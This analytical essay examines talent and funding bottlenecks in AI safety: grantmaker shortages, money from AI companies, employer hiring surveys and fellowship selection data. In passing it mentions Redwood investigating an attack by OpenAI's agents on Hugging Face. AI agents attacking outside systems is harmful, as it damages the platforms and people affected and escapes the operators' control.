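In Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO*, Alexander Berger recalls that when the organization began funding the field over a decade ago, it lacked both talented people to fund and a clear idea of what would help. In 2015, the year of Musk's gift, 80,000 Hours told its readers to worry more about talent gaps than funding gaps.

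That advice fitted 2022, when FTX was adding to Open Philanthropy's money, but it soon became outdated. In 2023 the Long-Term Future Fund estimated that it was about $450,000 a month short. Around the same time, Open Philanthropy's AI safety teams reported that they had money but too few staff to give it away. Whether a project faced a shortage of money or of grantmaking staff therefore depended on which funder would consider it.

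*It looks like there are some good funding opportunities* explained this division in late 2024. Open Philanthropy could not contribute to political campaigns and had decided against funding most agent-foundations research, the kind MIRI used to do. Groups it would not fund had access to only about a quarter of the philanthropic money, and in a recent Survival and Flourishing Fund round they had to meet a standard 1.5 to 3 times higher than other applicants did. A mathematician studying ideal reasoners could therefore accurately describe the field as short of money, even if someone testing language models described it as short of people.

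By 2026 the most prominent complaint was about a shortage of grantmakers. In March, Hazell wrote in *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker* (2026) that he could imagine money becoming the bottleneck one day, but that the field was far from that. Muehlhauser's *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* (2026) followed in May. Luke Muehlhauser had been looking for "superhero mathematicians" at the Singularity Institute in 2012. He was now at Coefficient and trying to find people to help it spend about $1 billion a year.

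A rejected applicant replied angrily that safety organisations advertise a desperate need for people, then blame a lack of funding when they turn good candidates away. Both statements can be honest. If Coefficient takes six months to consider a training programme's funding request, Coefficient is short of staff and the programme is short of money while it waits. The applicant is still right to object to advertisements that encourage everyone to apply for posts that few could get.

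### Too few people to give the money away

Hazell, who had just left Coefficient after two and a half years as a grantmaker, estimated that 30 to 60 people in the world investigate and recommend AI safety grants full-time. He said the estimate took him 20 minutes and that he had low confidence in it. Including managers, advisers and people in related jobs would raise it to 70 to 90. Dividing Manifund's totals by 30 to 60 grantmakers gives $9 million to $19 million per grantmaker in 2025, and $31 million to $62 million in 2026.

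Hazell uses the term passive grantmaking for waiting for proposals, checking them and suggesting changes. In active grantmaking, the grantmaker works out what the field lacks, designs a project to supply it and persuades somebody to run it, which takes far longer per dollar spent. Coefficient closed an open call for AI governance proposals partly to free staff for active grantmaking.

Hazell regularly saw Coefficient reject proposals that were probably good enough, or leave them waiting, because nobody had time to examine them. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* quotes his former colleague Jake Mendel, who wrote that if people wish Coefficient were doing something, there is a good chance that it simply lacks the capacity to think about it much. Muehlhauser reported that Coefficient often hired fewer people in a round than it had planned, and that it had extended its latest deadline because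 too few people had applied.

The blogger Scott Alexander named five organisations that he thought could each use another $10 million, and questioned why Coefficient needed more staff to give it to them. The Survival and Flourishing Fund hires temporary evaluators, sometimes including him, who spend a month or two deciding where to send millions of dollars. He argued that Coefficient could do the same if this approach works, and that the fund should stop using it if it doesn't.

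Muehlhauser replied that a good organisation may lack money because it wants to depend less on Coefficient, because its next project is worthwhile but less valuable than the alternatives, or because its request is waiting in a queue. He said that most new staff time would go into strategy and active grantmaking, which temporary evaluators rarely do. This is a fair answer about new projects, but he largely concedes Alexander's point about organisations waiting in the queue, since a quicker and rougher check would get them their money sooner. One participant had the impression that funders were already investigating grants less rigorously than a year before.

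Another reader disputed the shortage of grantmakers. If about 1,400 people work on AI safety and 50 make grants, each grantmaker has 28 workers to fund, or about three organisations of ten people, and many of those workers are at companies that need no grants. A Coefficient grantmaker replied that what mattered was how many people *could* work on safety if funded, and that much of the job is finding them. The reader thought that number was close to everyone alive, and suspected that some grantmakers would do more good by running projects themselves. Neither side had data on what an additional grantmaker achieves. Muehlhauser expected a new recruit to direct more than $30 million in the first year, but this measures spending, and some of the same grants might have been made a year later anyway.

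Critics also doubt whether the people in these jobs are qualified. Several of Coefficient's governance grantmakers started straight from university or during graduate study, and few have worked in political advocacy, although they decide which advocates to fund. A governance grantmaker who spoke to Zurek for *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* gave three replies:

- An experienced safety specialist usually has more valuable work to do elsewhere.
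- Experienced people from outside the field do not always share its aims, so it is often a better bet to hire a committed young person and wait for them to learn.
- Advocates learn little from experience anyway, because they seldom find out which of their actions changed a policy.

The last reply also seems to weaken the case for waiting for a young recruit to learn. If advocates cannot tell what worked, a grantmaker who watches them from a distance will find it even harder. Years in a legislature teach practical things too, such as who drafts a bill and when it can still be changed. Zurek notes that the grantmaker who gave these replies had also entered the job early in their career.

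Muehlhauser said that his young recruits had moved large sums and helped to set strategy within 18 months, but that Coefficient can hire only so many of them before it needs more experienced managers. Hazell agreed that senior people are scarcer. In one year Longview grew from four grantmakers to ten and Coefficient's technical team tripled, so a lack of managers may well limit further growth.

Some evidence suggests that the constraint loosened during 2026. By 15 October Coefficient's careers page listed no open posts, though five months earlier it could not find enough candidates. It may have filled the posts or run out of managers. It had also found ways to spend more money per grantmaker. The average grant from its main AI fund rose from $1.7 million in 2025 to $3.2 million in 2026, according to its incomplete public records. In September it handed its grants for people changing careers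 to BlueDot Impact, a training organisation that takes an average of 12 days to decide on such applications and five days for smaller grants.

### Money from the AI companies

Funding may soon grow much faster than the number of grantmakers. The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, owns 26 per cent of the company, a stake worth about $130 billion, according to Observer's *Bret Taylor Leads OpenAI Foundation’s $1B Drive for A.I. Safety and Health* (2026). The foundation pledged $25 billion for health and "AI resilience" in October 2025, without setting a deadline, and promised in March 2026 to give at least $1 billion within about a year, according to WTOP News' *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1B in grants* (2026). It gave away $7.6 million in 2024, including $950,000 to Berkeley for research on controlling superintelligent systems.

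Little of the new money has visibly reached safety researchers. In June 2026 the foundation said it was finalising more than $130 million in AI resilience grants. By 1 November it had named three people working on AI resilience, but it had not published a list of the grants or offered a way to apply for safety funding. The programme also covers natural disease outbreaks and the effects of AI on young people, so most people in the field would count only part of it as AI safety. Manifund's forecast of $250 million for 2026 could therefore be far too high.

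Money from Anthropic's founders and staff is further off, because most of their wealth is in shares that they cannot easily sell before the company lists on a stock market. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, reported on 4 September that the next wave of giving, which could reach $40 billion a year, depended on listings by Anthropic and OpenAI. In the central forecast of *AI safety philanthropic capital*, the money that donors can spend does not jump until 2028. That model starts with more than $300 billion in gross wealth, but the amount that goes to safety each year depends on when owners can sell, how much they give and which causes they choose, since even a donor who worries about AI may give most of the money to global health.

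80,000 Hours' *Grantmaking for AI safety* predicts billions of extra dollars a year if a reasonable share goes to safety, and predicts that the field will need dozens of new grantmakers. The arithmetic supports this. If safety received another $5 billion a year and each grantmaker could handle $30 million to $100 million, the field would need 50 to 167 more grantmakers, at least as many as the midpoint of Hazell's estimate of the worldwide total. Fewer would be needed if donors made larger grants to organisations they already trusted, but those organisations would then have to find people to hire.

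Money from AI companies also creates a conflict of interest, since safety researchers are supposed to scrutinise those companies. Redwood, for example, investigated the attack by OpenAI's agents on the software platform Hugging Face in July 2026. A funder with shares in OpenAI would lose money if such an investigation went badly for the company. Moskovitz and Tuna moved their Anthropic stake into a nonprofit vehicle in early 2025. Forbes India valued the stake at about $500 million in mid-November. Astralis, the foundation Hazell joined, accepts nothing from major AI companies or their employees.

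New funders also recruit from existing ones, which does not increase the number of experienced grantmakers. The OpenAI Foundation hired its head of life sciences from Coefficient, and in July 2026 it hired Michael Belinsky, who had led AI safety grants at Schmidt Sciences. By 1 November, Schmidt Sciences had not named a successor or announced any awards from its three AI safety funding calls of 2026, although it had promised decisions on two of them by the summer.

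## What employers say they cannot find

Coefficient Giving is one of many employers in AI safety that report trouble hiring. The careers charity 80,000 Hours began collecting such reports in August 2016, when it asked 16 organisations connected with effective altruism whom they wanted to recruit. Ten wanted generalist researchers, who can investigate almost any subject, according to the charity's *What skills are effective altruist organisations missing* (2017). It gave longer surveys to 38 people in 2017 and 37 in 2018, most of them at a leaders' meeting in Oakland, California.

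### The price of a recent hire

To measure how badly organisations needed people, 80,000 Hours asked leaders in its *2018 talent gaps survey* to imagine that a typical recent hire could not work for them or anyone else for three years, and to say how much money they would need today to make up for the loss. It had asked a similar question in 2017 and published the answers in *What are the most important talent gaps in the effective altruism community?*

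| | Median, 2017 | Median, 2018 | Middle 80% of answers, 2018 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Senior hire | $1 million | $3 million | $380,000 to $20 million |
| Junior hire | $250,000 | $450,000 | $60,000 to $3.2 million |

The median for a senior hire tripled in a year while the average fell slightly. That can easily happen when only about 25 people answer and their answers vary widely. Leaders also rated how much each kind of shortage held them back, on a scale from 0 to 4. In 2018, the average rating was 2.8 for talent and 1.5 for funding.

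The prices are additional donations that leaders said they would give up, not wages they offered to pay. 80,000 Hours expected different answers if the money had to come from existing budgets. An organisation with little use for more money will name a high price for almost anyone. For example, if a leader thinks an extra $1 would do only as much good as 10 cents of the current budget, work worth $300,000 of that budget would get a price of $3 million. A high price could therefore reflect either an exceptional employee or an organisation with little use for more money.

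Readers were puzzled that the organisations had hired only about 30 to 50 people between them in the previous year and were turning away applicants who looked qualified. In *Many EA orgs say they place a lot of financial value on…* (October 2018), 80,000 Hours tried to explain this by pointing out that leaders had priced people they had already found, trained and learned to trust, while the next hire would still have to go through all of that. Suppose each search and the training that follows use $100,000 worth of senior staff time, and one recruit in three works out. A leader could value a successful recruit at $450,000 and still expect a gain of only $50,000 from the next search, before paying any salary.

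One commenter thought it was misleading for organisations to call themselves "talent-constrained" when they could not use the talent that applied, since nobody would call an organisation funding-constrained if it could not use more funding. The survey question's writer replied that its framing was "probably a mistake", because a past hire and a future one differ in value much more than most readers had realised. In May 2019, 80,000 Hours wrote in *Why do some organisations say their recent hires are worth so much?* that mistakes were probably pushing the estimates up. It still believed that leaders valued recent hires very highly, plausibly above a six-figure annual donation, but no longer considered the precise figures a reliable guide for job seekers or funders.

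The leaders' comments about pay are more useful than the prices they put on hires. In 2017 80,000 Hours asked those who felt most short of talent how they might spend more money on attracting people. One guessed that paying 50 per cent more would raise hiring by about 10 per cent and total costs by about 30 per cent. An organisation that spends $1 million a year and hires two people a year would then spend an extra $300,000 a year to gain one more hire every five years, or $1.5 million per extra hire. That is more than the 2017 median price for a senior hire, so a leader could believe the high prices and still refuse to raise pay. Raising pay looks much better if existing staff also work harder or stay longer, as the same leader thought they might.

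Other leaders disagreed about what was wrong. One wrote that more qualified people "just don't really exist". Another thought that plenty of people could eventually do the work, but that organisations were slow to trust and train them. A third would raise salaries and spend more on recruiting, because many good candidates had probably never heard of the jobs.

Very few of these leaders worked on AI. The 2018 group included one person each from OpenAI, DeepMind, MIRI and the Center for Human-Compatible AI, alongside people from animal and global health charities. 80,000 Hours asked how much Open Philanthropy should pay to gain one more person who could get a technical safety job at OpenAI, DeepMind or MIRI. The median answer was $2.5 million, but only 18 people responded, and most of them would never employ such a researcher.

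The answers about skills suggest a different problem. In 2018, 23 leaders said that effective altruism as a whole would need more government and policy experts, more than named any other skill, but only seven said that their own organisation would. The 2017 answers were nearly the same. Leaders apparently thought that somebody ought to employ these experts, but 80,000 Hours could not tell whether they meant governments, existing think tanks or organisations not yet founded. A survey of employers is a poor way to find such a shortage because it cannot include organisations that do not exist yet.

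Later surveys of leaders had similar limits. The organisers of the 2019 meeting acknowledged in *EA Leaders Forum survey on EA priorities data and analysis* that its attendees were unusually focused on the long-term future. Rethink Priorities' *Meta Coordination Forum 2024 talent need survey* covered 25 people at another leaders' meeting and seven from other organisations. Respondents rated leadership and strategy as the most valuable skills to recruit for, but they were again judging the needs of effective altruism as a whole.

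A reader of the 2018 follow-up explained the puzzle by separating senior jobs from junior ones. For senior jobs, organisations would hire almost anyone who could already run a research group or manage operations, but very few people could. For junior jobs, there were more talented people than places, because each recruit needed supervision. The reader worried that a promising 23-year-old management consultant might read that organisations were desperate for talent, leave a good career and spend years on failed applications.

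### Connectors, iterators and amplifiers

In the winter and spring of 2024, MATS staff interviewed senior researchers, leaders of organisations, funders and others in AI safety to investigate an often repeated claim that the field was mainly short of research leaders. They held 31 interviews, each lasting between 30 minutes and two hours. They found that the claim applied mostly to medium-sized organisations, and that even there an ability to work with people often mattered more than original insights.

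MATS sorted researchers into three types: iterators, who run experiments; amplifiers, who manage and coordinate; and connectors, who open new lines of research by linking theory with experiments. It gave Paul Christiano as one example of a connector.

| Employer or setting | Most wanted | Next |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Safety teams at large AI companies | Iterators | Amplifiers |
| Technical organisations with fewer than 10 staff | Iterators | Machine-learning engineers |
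| Technical organisations with 10 to 30 staff | Amplifiers | Iterators |
| Independent research | Iterators | Connectors |

The AI companies most wanted iterators, people who could work through the long lists of experiments that nobody had time to run. They also set a very high standard for programming, because weak programmers soon get lost in their enormous codebases. Small organisations usually began with one connector who had an idea and needed others to test it, and they rarely wanted a second connector with a different idea. As they approached 20 staff, they needed somebody to manage people and projects. Universities also wanted iterators most, but they valued connectors more than the companies did.

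Few employers were looking for connectors, although many applicants to MATS and similar programmes hoped to become one. When MATS asked an interviewee whether another "big ideas" person would help, the interviewee said the ideas would have to be really good, since plenty of people already had bad ones.

A commenter thought this result came from asking existing organisations how many connectors they need, which is like asking a company how many chief executives it wants. A connector may be most useful founding a new organisation, which would compete with the interviewees for staff and money. MATS answered that it had deliberately said little about what new organisations would need. Its ranking is therefore a fair guide to getting a job in 2024, but it poorly reflects which kind of researcher the field most lacked.

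The three types also differ in how easily an employer can find them outside AI safety. MATS thought it nearly impossible to hire a connector from elsewhere, because people learn to reason about AI safety mainly by spending a long time doing it. An iterator from another field might need six months or more of training. Amplifiers were plentiful elsewhere, and organisations often succeeded in hiring ones with little AI safety experience, but too few were arriving. If that is right, the field had too few managers mainly because it recruited them badly or offered them too little, not because the skill is rare.

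A member of Anthropic's interpretability team questioned whether AI companies mostly wanted iterators. In April 2024 the team had called managers the most important role it was hiring for and said that a lack of them would probably limit its growth. MATS considered the two views compatible, because a company can need far more iterators than managers and still be unable to hire any iterators until it finds a manager. Interviewees would typically ask for 50 more iterators, 10 amplifiers to manage them and one or two connectors, and one manager makes room for five to ten iterators. MATS also predicted that Anthropic would relax its requirements if the shortage became serious enough, as DeepMind had done by letting some people manage staff without leading research.

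MATS initially decided to admit more iterators to its own programme because they were easier to identify and train, while taking care not to turn amplifiers away. About 18 months later, Ryan Kidd of MATS told the podcast Into AI Safety that recruiting amplifiers was the "low-hanging fruit" of field-building.

### Many juniors and few supervisors

John Teichman conducted 23 interviews for MATS in the last quarter of 2025. By then many talented juniors were entering the field, and technical organisations had too few senior people to supervise them. Employers therefore looked for people who could choose their own research problems and be useful almost at once.

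This explains why employers relied so heavily on references from colleagues they knew. A recruit who turns out to need constant help takes up the time of a senior researcher who is hard to replace. Ordinary academic references do little to prevent this because, as one employer complained, "every professor says their students are brilliant". Even a three-month fellowship project may be too short to tell an independent researcher from someone who does well only under close supervision. Yet some employers wanted shorter, four-week trials so they could try out four or five times as many people. The trainees would produce less research, but the employers would find out sooner whom they could work with.

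MATS proposed that mentors fill in a standard evaluation of each trainee, covering research judgement, speed, communication and independence. This would help strong candidates who have worked with a known researcher, but not equally strong ones who haven't. A reader of Zurek's *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* complained that most fellowships and jobs are in the United States and Europe, and that the few open to the rest of the world are for technical people.

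Some jobs at the AI companies are out of reach even for good trainees, so training another hundred junior researchers would do little to fill them. The companies separate research from implementation, the work of building safety measures into products. An engineer might have to make a model refuse dangerous requests without making it worse at following harmless instructions or writing code. Implementation takes years of software experience, and people cannot learn it outside the companies, so the companies mostly give it to engineers they already employ.

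Employers expected AI tools to make the imbalance worse. Some teams at the leading companies told Teichman that their way of working had "completely changed" in three years, and teams were starting to let AI agents build whole software features. Senior engineers could spot and fix badly designed code from an agent, but juniors tended to accept it, and somebody later had to rewrite it. The organisations expected to need fewer juniors for technical work within two to five years, and more people who could judge which research was worth doing and direct AI systems to do it.

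Most of the technical organisations also expected connectors to become more valuable within two years, because AI would do more of the iterators' work. That would nearly reverse the 2024 ranking and could disadvantage people who trained as iterators because of it, though experienced iterators can develop the judgement that connectors need. A harder problem is that researchers usually learn this judgement by running experiments for someone else. An employer that gives those experiments to AI saves money now but stops training the senior people it expects to need.

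Forecasts like these deserve some suspicion. In 2024, interviewees' predictions about future needs differed. The 2025 employers agreed much more, perhaps because they had already seen the tools change their work or because they had all read the same predictions about AI.

### Security, policy and senior operations staff

In *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, based on sources she collected in late April 2026, Zurek agreed with MATS about senior researchers and considered research managers especially hard to find. She pointed out that a good research manager need not be a great researcher, so some people who plan to do research might achieve more by managing it.

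Information security is the work of protecting computer systems, including the files that make up an AI model, from theft and attack. Respondents to a 2023 survey often said they particularly needed security experts. Zurek also cites a recent analysis of the 80,000 Hours job board, in which nearly half of the posts at AI companies required security skills. Job advertisements are better evidence than interviews, because a company that advertises a post normally intends to fill it. But they are evidence of demand rather than shortage, because the analysis does not show how long the posts stayed empty. Few programmes train people for this work. Zurek was unsure how many more the field would need, because new AI models such as Anthropic's Mythos can do a growing share of it.

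Employers hiring for policy jobs said in the 2025 MATS interviews that they wanted technical knowledge and direct experience of government. Many technically strong candidates did not know which agencies existed, how Congress differs from the executive branch or how officials make policy. They could learn some of this from books, but not how to work with opponents, compromise and judge when a proposal might succeed. MATS suggested placing trainees in congressional offices, think tanks and government agencies.

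Zurek heard much the same from newer, unpublished sources, which also mentioned a need for experienced political operators. In the fullest public account she could find, from 2023, employers at think tanks, nonprofits and AI companies wanted researchers who could develop a useful programme of policy research, and some company teams wanted people to help implement policies. She was less certain about policy than about any other part of the field. Policy experts have been near the top of such lists since 2017, so a real need is plausible, but nobody has published a good recent survey of the organisations that would employ them.

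Zurek, drawing on her own interviews with five senior people and other unpublished data, reported that the scarcest operations staff were those able to be a head of operations or chief of staff. Employers wanted experienced people who shared the organisation's aims, but could mostly choose between "well-aligned juniors or unaligned seniors". One good head of operations might let an organisation hire several more researchers. MATS made the same argument for managers, but in both cases nobody has measured how many extra researchers such a person makes possible.

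There is even less evidence about leaders. Zurek had heard of a few organisations that spent a long time searching for a leader, and she suspected a wider shortage. She noted that a shortage would be hard to see because a researcher may fill the vacancy out of duty. She found no solid evidence that the field lacks people able to start organisations.

### Whether generalists are the larger gap

In mid-April 2026, at least three forum posts discussed the difficulty of hiring people for operations and field-building. The organisers of a new three-month residency for generalists made the strongest claim, that a shortage of generalists now limited the field more than anything else. In their experience, an advertisement for a research job often drew dozens of qualified applicants, while one for a non-research job might draw hundreds of applicants but no more than five who met the core requirements.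 The organisers had run training programmes for two years and talked to about 30 senior leaders, but they were also promoting a residency that would be more useful if their claim were true.

The organisers supported the claim by comparing training places. About 20 research fellowships would train 2,000 to 2,500 people in 2026, while about seven programmes for non-research roles would train around 300, or about one trainee in eight. That is roughly the share of non-research jobs in the field already, since the organisers estimated that a few thousand people do research in AI safety and a few hundred do other work. The comparison is evidence of a shortage only if the field needs a larger share of non-research staff than it has now.

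The figure of five or fewer suitable applicants is more informative, though it depends on the core requirements, which were general competence, strong commitment to the field's aims and a good knowledge of AI safety. The organisers thought that programme managers, unlike accountants and lawyers, needed that knowledge to recognise opportunities an outsider would miss.

*New talent is coming to AI safety* follows an earlier study of generalists. Several employers in that study said that an experienced professional could learn enough about AI safety in weeks, but that professional judgement takes years to develop. One organisation had hired a senior person with no background in the field. That person learned enough within weeks and made the organisation much more efficient. A reader who had run a regional AI safety group doubted that weeks would be enough without a great deal of individual mentoring.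 If the employers are right, organisations could end much of the shortage by hiring from ordinary businesses and charities. But if these recruits need as much mentoring as the reader suspects, they would depend on the same scarce mentors as junior researchers do.

That earlier study drew on only seven interviews and one written answer, though its organisers had approached about 20 organisations. The organisers were generalists trying to enter the field themselves, and said this might bias them towards finding a gap. One participant, who matched candidates with employers, said about half the posts they filled were related to operations. The leader of a small research organisation said finding operations staff was no longer among its main problems, because it had just hired someone through a referral. Of the 25 further interviews in *New talent is coming to AI safety*, 18 were with experienced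 professionals trying to get in and seven were with leaders and recruiters. These interviews are much better evidence of how it feels to apply than of how badly employers need the applicants.

Readers also disputed whether the right people are rare. Zurek had written that there are almost no pools of experienced field-builders outside AI safety, apart from organisers of effective altruism groups. A reader objected that environmental, labour and religious movements have built fields for decades. The Sierra Club, an American environmental group founded about 130 years ago, has chapters in every state. Zurek replied that such people exist but are hard to find, since few have "field-building" in their job title. This is a much smaller problem than a lack of people with the skill, and a good recruiter could help with it.

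One reader suggested looking at what organisations spend on each kind of role instead of asking them about their hiring problems. The little evidence on pay counts against the claim that generalists are scarcer. Zurek reports that technical jobs typically pay more than field-building ones, which she gives as one reason the organisers of university AI safety groups still prefer research. Researchers may earn more simply because AI companies compete for them, so the pay gap is weak evidence of which role is scarcer. A rise in generalists' pay relative to researchers' would be much better evidence, but nobody seems to have published the figures.

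### How far to trust the answers

The studies agree on many points, but they are not independent, and the shortage reported in three places may come from one set of conversations. MATS chose its own interviewees, so it probably reached the employers who already hire its graduates. Kidd oversaw both rounds of interviews and commented on a draft of the review by Zurek, who had been in the field for four months and relied heavily on MATS. The estimate of 2,000 to 2,500 trainees appears in both her review and the announcement of the residency for generalists, and may well be a single estimate.

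MATS also has an interest in its 2025 conclusion that fellowships play a crucial role in hiring. But in the same report, MATS said that the field has more juniors than it can supervise. The shortage of supervisors is one of the more believable results because it is awkward for an organisation that mainly trains newcomers. The Anthropic team's search for managers also supports it, because the team published that need before anyone at MATS wrote about it.

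MATS left governance employers out of its 2024 analysis because it had too little data, and its 2025 study includes only a few. Statements about what "the field" needs are therefore mostly about technical research.

A manager interviewed about hiring needs can also ask for 50 iterators without having to pay them, and can ask for research judgement, programming skill and patience with colleagues all in one person. Some of the growing organisations told MATS in 2024 that people with strong research vision were often bad at compromise, so they gave up the vision and looked for someone easier to work with. That trade-off reveals more about their priorities than a list of everything they would like.

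When a reader asked how well the 2024 findings had held up, Teichman replied that MATS had not specifically assessed this. His impression was that the three types were still useful but that the emphasis was shifting, since the AI companies now wanted iterators with exceptional research judgement. He suggested checking again in two years. Nobody else seems to have formally checked either. MATS could start by using its own records to compare what each organisation asked for in 2024 with who it had hired by 2026. An organisation that asked for amplifiers and hired none may have found nobody suitable, or may never have wanted them much, so the check would also need to cover which posts it advertised and what it offered to pay.

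## Applications, rejections and unfilled posts

Employers in AI safety struggle to fill posts, yet most people who apply for work or training in the field get nothing. The best figures come from MATS, which had room for about 120 fellows in summer 2026. According to MATS's *B1 — How many applicants made it to each stage?*, this is how many people remained after each step:

| Step | People | Share of applicants |
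| --- | --- | --- |
| Applied | 2,203 | 100% |
| Met the minimum standard | 1,991 | 90.4% |
| Reached the mentors' review | 804 | 36.5% |
| Got an invitation to a test or interview | 519 | 23.6% |
| Ranked by at least one group of mentors | 189 | 8.6% |
| Received an offer | 126 | 5.7% |

An AI model removed applicants who clearly fell short, then scored the rest on research, technical and social skills. Mentors reviewed the highest scorers and ranked the ones they wanted. The 63 people whom mentors ranked but MATS could not place went on a waiting list.

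MATS's acceptance rate fell from 33 per cent in summer 2022, its first open round, to 4.3 per cent in summer 2025. The 2025 rate is about 7 per cent without the applicants who did not complete every stage, so acceptance rates are hard to compare between programmes, which may count applicants differently.

Pivotal's *Should I Apply to a 3.5% Acceptance-Rate Fellowship?* puts the acceptance rate at an estimated 3.5 per cent for Pivotal's own research fellowship and 1 to 5 per cent for many others. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* gives a rate of under 3 per cent for many fellowships, but the figure comes from data that Zurek had not yet published, so nobody else can check it. She adds that a few fellowships receive thousands of applications per cohort and reports anecdotally that jobs for generalists attract hundreds of applicants. One organisation told interviewers in 2026 that 670 people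 had applied for one special-projects post. The Anthropic Fellows Program and UK AISI do not seem to have published comparable totals.

These rates make the competition look worse than it is, because people apply to several programmes. Suppose 1,000 people apply to the same five programmes, each with 40 places. Each programme accepts 4 per cent of its applicants. If the programmes all choose different people, 200 applicants, or 20 per cent, get a place. If they all choose the same 40 people, 160 places stay empty until the programmes turn to their waiting lists. Overlapping choices may explain some of the empty places that Zurek found. MATS's *B2 — Stream–applicant matching* reports 108 acceptances from 126 offers.

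### The same complaint in 2019

Effective altruism also had many rejected applicants and worried employers in 2019. scottweathers mentions, in *In defence of epistemic modesty*, a "hugely popular" forum post from around then about how hard it was to get a job at an effective altruist organisation.

That March, a pseudonymous writer argued in *EA is vetting-constrained* (EA person, 2019) that the movement had billions of dollars and many talented people looking for work, but too few organisations to employ them, because funders were short of people to vet new ones. As a result, the writer said, the money went to established organisations that hardly needed it. One grantmaker had suggested that recipients spend a grant on child care and better electronics, which the writer took as a sign that the grantmaker knew of no good organisation short of money. The writer proposed vetting and funding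 more organisations, so that the capable applicants would find jobs.

A shortage of people to vet grants explains how a field can have money and applicants but few posts, and this explanation anticipated the 2026 complaints about too few grantmakers. But a new organisation also needs people to lead it and manage its recruits, and better vetting does not produce them. More places may not reduce rejections much. Pivotal grew from 15 places in 2024 to 38 in 2025 and still expected to turn away more than 96 per cent of applicants, because interest had grown too.

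### How a post can stay empty with suitable applicants

Employers also have to vet applicants, and small errors matter a great deal when most applicants are unsuitable. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 2,000 people apply for jobs and 100 of them are suitable. A screen that passes 80 per cent of the suitable people and 10 per cent of the rest would let through 80 suitable people and 190 unsuitable ones. The employer can then give those 270 people a second, independent test that is just as accurate, which would leave 64 suitable people and 19 unsuitable ones.

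| | Suitable | Unsuitable | Share suitable |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Applicants | 100 | 1,900 | 5% |
| After one screen | 80 | 190 | 30% |
| After two | 64 | 19 | 77% |

The first screen rejects nine out of ten unsuitable people, but so many apply that 190 of the 270 who pass are unsuitable. If a good recruit is worth $300,000 to the employer and a bad one costs it $200,000 in wasted supervision, hiring at random from the 270 would lose about $52,000 on average. The employer would do better to leave the post empty, even though 80 of the people who passed could do the job.

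After the second test, the same gamble would gain about $186,000. But spending two hours on each of 270 people takes 540 hours, more than three months of full-time work, and the best judges are usually the senior staff the field lacks. The second test also raises the number of suitable people wrongly rejected from 20 to 36. Real tests tend to misjudge the same people, so a second one would probably help less than in this example.

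Relying on recommendations from trusted colleagues takes much less work than testing applicants. Suppose colleagues can vouch for 20 of the 100 suitable applicants, and wrongly vouch for two others. An employer that considers only those 22 people will pick a suitable one 91 per cent of the time without testing anybody. With five posts to fill, it has no reason to look further. The other 80 suitable people therefore have no chance, because nobody the employer trusts has worked with them. They are likely to include people changing careers and people who live far from the field's main offices.

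In summer 2026, MATS mentors ranked 19.6 per cent of applicants who had a referee at an AI safety organisation and 7.2 per cent of those who did not, according to MATS's *B4 — Do references (and their type) predict ranking?*. They ranked 4.4 per cent of applicants with a referee from an industry other than AI. Some of the gap must reflect real differences between applicants, since people with a referee at a safety organisation have often already done safety work. The group without such a referee also includes people whom MATS rejected before they had named any referee. A referee at a safety organisation helps at MATS but is not required, since 140 of the 189 people whom mentors ranked did not have one.

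Such a referee seems to add little to what a careful reviewer can learn from the rest of an application. In an earlier cohort, mentors gave fellows who had one an average rating of 7.65 out of 10, compared with 7.31 for the others. MATS's *D3 — Do referee types predict mentor evaluations?* found that knowing about the referee did not improve predictions of these ratings once the reviewers' scores were known. Only 59 fellows had the data needed for that test, so it could have missed a modest effect.

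OpenAI's new safety fellowship requires no particular credentials but does require letters of reference, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI opens applications for an external AI safety research fellowship* (2026). Someone who learned the subject alone at home may have real trouble getting those letters.

### Whether selection misses good people

MATS's *C2 — What application features predict mentor-eval scores?* found that application data accounted for 8, 34 and 26 per cent of the variation in mentors' ratings of performance in three cohorts. MATS summarises this as less than 25 per cent, although two of the three figures are higher. It concludes that it can probably identify the weakest applicants, but that ranking people within the top fifth is "largely guesswork".

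Other organisations may be guessing even more. People interviewed in 2026 estimated that recruiters spend between 30 seconds and about five minutes on an application. Some recruiters also met applicants who could not discuss the experience on their own CVs, presumably because AI tools had helped to write them. One organisation found that candidates with impressive records in operations did surprisingly badly in work trials, while someone with a less obvious background did very well.

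Scores on a coding test predicted who got into three MATS cohorts, but had almost no correlation with how mentors later rated the people admitted. MATS (2026) recommends dropping the test or giving it less weight. The case for this is weaker than it looks, because only people who were admitted received ratings. Most of them had done well on the test, and those admitted despite a poor score were probably strong in some other way. The test could therefore be excellent at screening out people who cannot program, even if it doesn't predict ratings among those who get in. MATS could check this by admitting a few low-scoring applicants by lottery.

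Nobody knows how many good applicants are turned away, because nobody tracks what happens to them afterwards. Some succeed later. MATS found that returning applicants do better than first-time ones, though they may have improved since their first attempt, or only the stronger ones may have tried again.

Programmes could save a lot of effort by sharing their assessments of applicants. *Thoughts on interviewing candidates for AI safety* suggests that fellowships write letters of recommendation for good candidates they cannot take, so that the next fellowship can spend less time assessing them. A commenter on *How to properly reject AI safety fellowship applicants* goes further and suggests that organisations that need similar skills recruit together. The American government's former Presidential Management Fellowship similarly let candidates who passed one national assessment seek work at any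 federal agency.

However, when employers share a screen, good applicants lose the second chance that separate screens would give them. In the invented example, a suitable person has an 80 per cent chance of passing one screen and a 96 per cent chance of passing at least one of two independent screens. If both employers rely on the same screen, the chance stays at 80 per cent, and both reject the other 20 per cent of suitable people. Letters for promising candidates avoid most of this problem, as long as employers don't treat the lack of a letter as a bad sign.

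### Whether enough applicants are good enough

Junior research programs seem to have more qualified applicants than places. MATS's mentors ranked 189 people for about 120 places in summer 2026. They would probably have accepted more people than they ranked, since a mentor with room for one fellow has little reason to rank ten.

A lack of willing mentors does not fully explain why there were so few places. MATS's *Summer 2025* mentions 115 applications from prospective mentors for a programme that had 57 mentors. A year later there were 100 mentors, according to MATS's *Summer 2026*, but the number of fellows had risen only from 98 to 120, so the average number of fellows per mentor fell from 1.7 to 1.2. Perhaps the newer mentors had less time, or MATS ran short of money, housing or applicants it considered good enough.

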